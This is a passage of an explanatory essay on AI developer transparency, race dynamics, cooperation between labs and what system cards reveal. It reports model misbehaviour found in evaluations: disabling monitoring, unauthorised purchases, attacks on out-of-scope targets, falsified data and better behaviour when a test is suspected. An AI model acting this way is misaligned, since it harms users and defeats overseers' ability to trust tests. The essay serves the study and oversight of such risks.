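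Bostrom points out that companies would still have several reasons to do research. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor gets a head start. Doing research helps a company's staff understand what others discover. A company can also give an idea away and earn money from something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm offers a program for free and charges for support. Openness helps with recruitment too, because talented researchers like to publish to build their reputations. Researchers at different companies would also duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom concludes that a general rule requiring openness could either speed up AI research or slow it down, but that a single company choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up.

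Most safety disclosures do not require a company to reveal its methods. OpenAI could report how often o1 tried to disable its monitoring without explaining how to build o1. Training data is a harder case, because competitors, as well as copyright holders and safety researchers, want to know what a developer used. A law can require a summary of the sources without requiring the developer to disclose the filters and proportions that make the data valuable.

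### The short run and the long run

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be beneficial in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He worried more about the long run, when companies might be close to building AI far more capable than people.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. The leader may then be unable to slow down. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead could fall five months behind a rival that skips it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

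A close race has an advantage too, because it makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. However, Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote in an email quoted by Willison (2024) that sharing everything was right in the short run because it helped recruitment, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer. He worried that an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware could use the science to build an unsafe system.

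A company that starts open and closes later may not get the benefits of both policies. Bostrom notes that a company that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything.

His conclusions differ according to what the developer is open about:

| Subject of the disclosure | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Risks and safety techniques | Good, if it does not reveal too much else |
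| Values, goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and favours projects whose goals many people share |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but potentially dangerous when advanced AI is close |

An article from the Future of Life Institute simplifies this to a distinction between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as code and research papers.

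Bostrom also gives a reason why outsiders might help more with safety than with capabilities. A company that overestimates its model's programming ability soon finds out, because the programs do not work. If it overestimates the model's safety, it may not find out until something goes badly wrong, so on safety it has more need of people who do not share its optimism.

Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and his concern about shared algorithms applies less while computing power is so expensive, because a company without the necessary chips cannot catch up just by reading a paper.

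### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its model Mythos 5. This helps governments, but it also lets competitors estimate how far behind they are. They might give up the race or cut corners to catch up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

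A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the other team has two options:

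- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so this is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The team behind has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

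With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.7, the other team would overtake, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to that team and losing only 0.28. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 70%.

Now suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ is 1, the safety level is 0.83 when enmity is 0.6, and 0.5 when enmity is 1. Both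 are higher than the levels the leader chose when everyone knew its lead was 0.3.

A company that publishes nothing still knows how good its own models are. Secrecy therefore does not produce that kind of ignorance, and the argument for secrecy is weaker than it seems. The useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that also know their rival's. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities they might have. A higher µ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

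| What each team knows | µ = 1, enmity 0.6 | µ = 1, enmity 1 | µ = 2, enmity 0.6 | µ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 17% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 58% | 67% | 21% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 48% | 67% | 27% | 42% |

Letting the teams see each other's capabilities reduces the risk or leaves it the same when µ is 1, but increases it when µ is 2. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close together. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, but this overstates their results.

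Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change another assumption, that the highest score always wins. In their version a team that is behind may get lucky. How much a lead matters depends on what they call decisiveness, *m*. If two teams' scores after subtracting safety are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

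where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is very large, as in the original model.

When teams learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close together cut corners. In the paper's main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition when *m* is above 6, so public information is more dangerous than private information. Below 6, public information is safer because cutting corners no longer gives a closely matched team much advantage. Teams that do not know even their own capability are still at least as safe as those that do.

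Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. By contrast, the United States learned from the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 that its rival was ahead but could be caught, and the space race began. These cases are weak evidence for the theory, because the paper uses only one race for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private).

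It is unclear how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But the company with the second-best model can still sell it and try again a few months later, so a small lead doesn't usually decide the race. The case for secrecy would become stronger if companies believed that one of them was about to win permanently.

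Neither model is an argument against disclosing safety practices. In both, the teams take risks partly because they cannot rely on each other to be careful. If they could verify each other's safety levels, they might be able to agree on higher ones, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements. A leader may even be able to secure restraint by sharing some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the country behind agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology.

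### Telling only some people

Tiered disclosure is the standard answer to the objections about trade secrets and misuse.

Anthropic redacted the public version of its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (Anthropic, 2025). It removed text that would help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text that was of too little benefit to the public. METR and an internal review team saw the unredacted report and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

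A trusted reader can find mistakes that the public cannot. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and said that none of them believed the model had reached the relevant threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the questionnaire, and pointed out that when employees were asked how likely it was that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as months of public use, and considered the evidence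 in Anthropic's report inadequate.

The public benefited from this scrutiny without seeing the survey, but it has to trust METR. METR had a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants to end the general veto in future. Even an unused veto matters, because readers may wonder whether a harsher review would have been published. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if none had followed.

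Anthropic's August report is an example of redaction without an outside reader. Anthropic redacted one incident in full. It also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. According to The Next Web, the model's review ranked the redacted incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The model also wrote that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this criticism but still left the incident out.

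The public therefore knows that something important is missing, but not whether Anthropic removed it to protect people, protect its business or avoid embarrassment. An outside reviewer could have told them the reason. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so. The only published opinion on the redaction came from one of Anthropic's own products. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls the report moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

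Officials do not always get full answers either. In a letter to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered questions from members of Congress. One question was whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

Companies can make redactions easier to trust without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted material among several outside reviewers, according to an article on Webull. Some laws now also set rules for redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted.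 Readers who trust METR can therefore tell whether a redaction affected the conclusions, which is what they most need to know about it.

Tiered disclosure helps with gaming too, because an auditor can use test questions that the developer has never seen. It does little to reduce cost, since someone has to prepare several versions of each document. It may also increase false comfort, because "experts have checked it" is more reassuring than a long report that nobody has read. Members of the public cannot check the redacted text to see whether the reassurance is justified, but they can find out who chose the experts and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing bad news.

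## Why would companies and governments cooperate on safety, and what breaks cooperation?

A company that wants to be careful may still race if it expects its rivals to race. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even when all of them would be better off investing more.

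In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators set minimum standards. These pressures are weaker for advanced AI. Customers can hardly judge a model's safety, and much of the harm would fall on other people. A court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a disaster that costs a hundred times the company's value is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. Regulators may need years to write a rule, whereas a company that chooses to be cautious immediately faces a delayed release.

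Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation likelier. A company has more reason to cooperate if it:

- trusts that the others will cooperate too
- gains a lot when everyone cooperates
- loses little if it cooperates and the others do not
- gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation
- loses a lot when nobody cooperates.

Trust can be expressed as a probability and the other four factors as payoffs, so a small game can show how they interact.

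### A game between two developers

Two developers each decide whether to be cautious or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff, in hypothetical units.

| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **The developer races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both developers prefer mutual caution, which gives them 4 each, to a race, which gives them 2 each. But a developer with a cautious rival does better by racing if that gives it 5, though not if it gives it 3.

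If racing against a cautious rival is worth 3, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will be cautious expects 2 from caution and 2.5 from racing, so it races, although both would prefer that neither raced.

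Credible information can be enough to prevent this. In the earlier example, a strict auditor's approval raised the chance that a developer was careful from 50% to 82%. That is above 2/3, so two developers that have passed such an audit can both be cautious. The lax auditor's approval raised the chance only to 53%, so two developers that had passed only the lax audit would still race.

Trust is harder to achieve with more companies. If a single company that races spoils the result for everyone, a developer needs a 2/3 chance that all of its rivals are cautious. With five rivals who decide independently, each must have about a 92% chance of being cautious.

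If racing against a cautious rival is worth 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields 5 instead of 4 when the rival is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 when the rival races, so it is better in both cases. Even a perfect audit does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious still does better by racing.

A penalty does help. If a regulator takes 3 from any developer that races, racing yields 2 against a cautious rival and −1 against a racing one. Caution still yields 4 and 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases, and neither developer has to trust the other. Both end up with 4 instead of 2 without incurring the penalty, so a company could sincerely ask for a rule that would penalize it for racing.

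However, the regulator has to notice the racing. If it catches half of the racers, the expected penalty is 1.5, and caution is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50% likely to be cautious. If it catches a third, the expected penalty is 1, and a developer has no reason to be cautious unless it is certain that its rival will be. Disclosure therefore matters in this game too, but it has to reach the regulator.

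Repeated interaction can partly replace the regulator. Suppose the developers play round after round, each can see what the other did, and each stays cautious until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. That loss is large enough to deter it if, after each round, there is at least a 1/3 chance of another. But it won't deter a developer that expects its next model to decide the race permanently, because that developer expects no later rounds.

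### Which game are the companies in?

Public statements are poor evidence of which game companies are playing, because in both games a company gains when its rival is cautious, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to praise restraint. What a company does after learning that a rival has slowed down would be better evidence. The industry resembles the stag hunt if the company slows down too, and the prisoner's dilemma if it hurries to take the rival's customers. Records of how executives weighed a delay would also help, as would figures for the sales lost because of it.

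In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite what it described as a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews. Its rivals kept releasing models. A critical Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, notes that Anthropic launched a new Claude model after Dario Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, and that Google then released Gemini 4. This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but it is weak evidence because both companies had presumably done most of the work on those models before OpenAI paused. A better test would be whether they started large new training runs during the pause.

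Anthropic later postponed such a run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company had moved the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

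Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and he did not make it conditional on what other companies did. If he expected them to carry on, neither version of the game describes Anthropic's choice, since a developer that gets 0 from being cautious alone would never choose it. The actual payoff may be higher, because a delay can protect a company's weights from theft and may impress recruits and legislators. If these benefits raise the payoff above 2, a developer should be cautious even when its rival races.

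The two companies also describe the problem differently. OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, which is the difficulty in the stag hunt. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and only a law can secure wide compliance, which is the remedy for the prisoner's dilemma. Both may be right about different decisions, since few companies would abandon a safety test to gain two days on a cautious rival, but many more might to gain a year.

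### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that the industry limit how far AI may exceed human capabilities. They argued that even a system that shares its developers' intentions could escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand.

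Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed an agreed threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can monitor what their models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would let a company take precautions without falling behind its rivals.

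A threshold would define "racing", which nobody can check for or punish without a definition. But as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The proposal could therefore work if companies would keep to the limits once reassured that their rivals will too, but not if they would break them even when they knew a rival was being cautious.

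Companies also need a common way to measure how close they are to a threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

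log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is the mathematical constant *e* raised to that power. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity 2.52. On average it was as uncertain as someone guessing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

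Pachocki links particular scores to particular abilities. The third column of this table converts his figures, assuming that he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A later model that OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
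| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

Pachocki's main argument is that perplexity stays useful after other tests become too easy. The benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by GPT-4, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. Developers can also measure it during pre-training, so a company could see that it was approaching a limit and stop. He wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought.

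A limit on perplexity would make developers stop and check at a point where something new may have emerged. He does not claim that a score reveals how dangerous a model is. Nobody knew beforehand, for example, that groundbreaking mathematics would appear at around 0.76.

However, scores are difficult to compare between companies, because developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the result. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 91 for each. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.91, while one that divides it into 80 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.14 and looks much worse.

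Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, which are measured on the company's internal code. Pachocki chose this measurement because OpenAI relies on it most. Nobody outside the company has the code, so they cannot repeat the test or run a rival's model on it.

Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. It measures the result of pre-training, but a model can do far more by reasoning at length before it answers, without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they are almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have restricted very little of the progress between them. If companies agreed to such a limit now, they could comply and put their effort into post-training instead.

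Finally, part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can score 0, and nobody knows how low a score can go. Pachocki expects that scores will improve more slowly as models approach this limit, but that each small improvement will then bring a larger gain in ability. The spacing of the thresholds would have to allow for that.

An independent evaluator could solve some of these problems. It could keep a text secret, run every company's pre-trained models on it, and score each model per character instead of per token. Companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the scores are worth having even if they can't be compared between companies, because the trend within one company shows whether progress is accelerating. He has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

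For now, OpenAI's rivals can learn from the scores how capable its models are, but not how careful the company is. Pachocki acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This can make a close race more dangerous, as in the race model with known capabilities. The scores would be evidence of caution only if there were an agreed limit to compare them with. OpenAI has accepted the drawback of disclosing them before knowing whether other companies will agree to anything.

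### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

Some cooperation requires no limits or penalties. A company that warns its rivals about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards gives up very little, and it benefits if they do the same. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

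An agreement to slow down requires much more of each company, and it may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, the price of bread goes up. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that someone could likewise describe a joint slowdown in AI as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shelters joint research, gives only partial protection.

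The bakery problem also applies to the cooperation game, which counts only the developers' gains. Two companies that agreed to delay new models to save money on chips and keep their prices high might also get 4 each, at their customers' expense. To tell this apart from cooperation on safety, an official has to check whether the delay makes anyone safer.

In September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

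Most officials who have spoken about an antitrust exemption think it is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures. Lehane, too, said OpenAI did not need a waiver to discuss safety with its rivals.

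This is convincing for warnings but less so for a slowdown. The 2014 statement covered technical threats, which it contrasted with sensitive matters such as prices, output and business plans. A model's release date and planned capabilities are business plans. The statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on them, and a company that guessed wrong could face private lawsuits as well as government action. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a proposed collaboration in advance. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection.

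OpenAI could publish its own perplexity scores without an agreement, but a private pact not to go below 0.70 would be an agreement between competitors. If Congress set the same limit, companies would be obeying the law. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Legislation is therefore the legally safest way to arrange a joint slowdown, but it is also the way that makes critics most suspicious.

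### Who writes the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. One example is a rule that only established companies can afford to follow.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, sees signs of this in AI. Speaking for himself, he said that companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow down. Anthropic later became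 a public company, 11 days before Amodei published his second essay.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the most specific accusation. According to OhmyNews, he claims that Anthropic's lobbyists want a proposed law to cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so a much higher threshold would still cover them. Sacks adds that a start-up adapting a downloaded model of that size would presumably take on all the same duties.

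If he is right about the lobbying, this is a reasonable objection to the threshold. It is weaker evidence of a plot against start-ups, since the EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models it presumes to pose systemic risk. Besides exempting small developers, legislators could count only the computing power a start-up adds to a downloaded model.

The companies reply that they are asking for rules that would cost them money too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it has already begun to follow his proposed principles voluntarily. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

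Legislators can judge Amodei's proposals by whom each would burden, without settling what his motives are. One proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*, is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. This would mainly delay the companies with the best models and give everyone else up to three months to catch up, so it would do little to keep out new competitors. Mandatory risk assessments with a low threshold would be much more effective at keeping them out. Some critics think Amodei wants too little regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

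Academic work suggests that capture more often has this opposite result. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. The study recorded experts' beliefs rather than measuring companies' influence, and the interviews took place before the companies' recent calls for a slowdown. Still, agenda-setting is a plausible worry about OpenAI's proposal. If OpenAI chooses perplexity as the measure, and is the only company to have published its scores, the debate may focus on pre-training and neglect the post-training that perplexity misses.

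Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of the industry. Officials who can run the tests themselves do not have to accept a company's choice of measure.

### When the regulator is also a customer

The developers in the prisoner's dilemma need a government that is willing to penalise racing, and governments may not be willing. Altman and Brockman connect countries' growing stake in the most capable systems with national security and competitiveness. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Two countries can therefore be in the same position as the two developers, but with no regulator above them.

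A government can also use its power as a customer to weaken an AI company's safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had an argument, since elected governments, not their suppliers, normally decide how to defend a country. But the label put Anthropic at risk of losing far more than one contract, and other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused.

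A developer that cooperates with the government reveals its models' weaknesses and how their safeguards work. It will be more reluctant to do so if another department could use the information against it in a contract dispute. Governments can reduce this fear by separating the officials who test models from those who buy them, and by limiting what the testers may share. In the United States, the testers belong to the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, although the Associated Press said in November that the testing center's staff were reporting to the White House.

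## What do developers publish about how their models work?

Leading AI companies describe their models in specifications, system prompts, training-data summaries and system cards, and some also publish research on what happens inside the models. Readers can learn a lot from these publications about what a model does, much less about how the company made it, and very little about why it gives a particular answer.

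### Specifications and system prompts

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers can also use a specification to train a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught GPT-6 Astra to understand the Model Spec using many varied examples of how its principles apply.

Specifications are especially useful when instructions conflict. Suppose an airline tells its chatbot to discuss only flights, and a passenger tells the chatbot to ignore the airline. OpenAI trains its models to give the airline's instructions priority. If OpenAI publishes that rule, the airline knows how the model it pays for is meant to handle the conflict.

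Outsiders can test whether a model behaves as its developer has said it should. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or believes to be under 18, so a journalist could open an account as a teenager and try to start a romantic roleplay. If Astra took part, that would prove the training had failed at least once, but even a hundred refusals, though encouraging, would not prove that it always works.

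A model's behaviour can differ greatly from what its developer intends, so a written policy alone does not show how the model will behave. OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when it must get a user's approval, for example before making certain purchases. In workplace tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, Astra still made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time with this policy in its instructions, and 6.8% of the time without it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 7.4% with the policy and 38.0% without it.

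A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message in every conversation. Products that use the same model can behave differently because their prompts differ. Judging by their scores in Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index, Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs had each published at least one default prompt by 2025.

Published prompts are easy to use because they are in plain language, and readers can compare versions to see what has changed. They also help readers interpret test results. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra deceives users, but left out the standard prompt that its products include to prevent this. The products should therefore deceive users less than the model did in the tests, but readers would need results with the prompt to know how much less. Readers also have to trust that the company uses the prompt it publishes, and most of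 a model's behaviour comes from its training rather than its prompt.

### What readers can check in a system card

Companies publish most of their information about risk in system cards, although some cards have come out after the models they describe. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, and revised it several times that month. Astra was OpenAI's most capable release at the time and its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

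One of the card's main claims is that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had each model produce the next turn from the same earlier conversation. A language model simulated the tools they tried to use. OpenAI's monitor then checked the turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), making Astra's rate 53% lower.

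Readers can check the division but not the figures of 34 and 73, because the tasks, simulator and monitor belong to OpenAI and the conversations include confidential work. OpenAI also reports some evidence against its own result. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, the reduction was about 57%. That makes this explanation less likely, though a model could also suspect a test without writing so.

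The card's claims vary a good deal in how far readers can check them:

| What OpenAI reports | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers | Most of it, by running the test on the released model |
| Results from UK AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | Whether the evaluators' own accounts agree with OpenAI's |
| A 53% reduction in serious misbehaviour on employees' coding tasks | Only the arithmetic and a few examples |
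| That OpenAI wrote several of the alignment tests after it had finished training Astra | Nothing, because only OpenAI has the records |
| That it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" | Nothing, because the description would fit almost any model |

The outside tests are valuable because they complicate OpenAI's account. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, which were also simulated, in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its behavior.

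Apollo had three days to test Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, and OpenAI, to its credit, published these findings.

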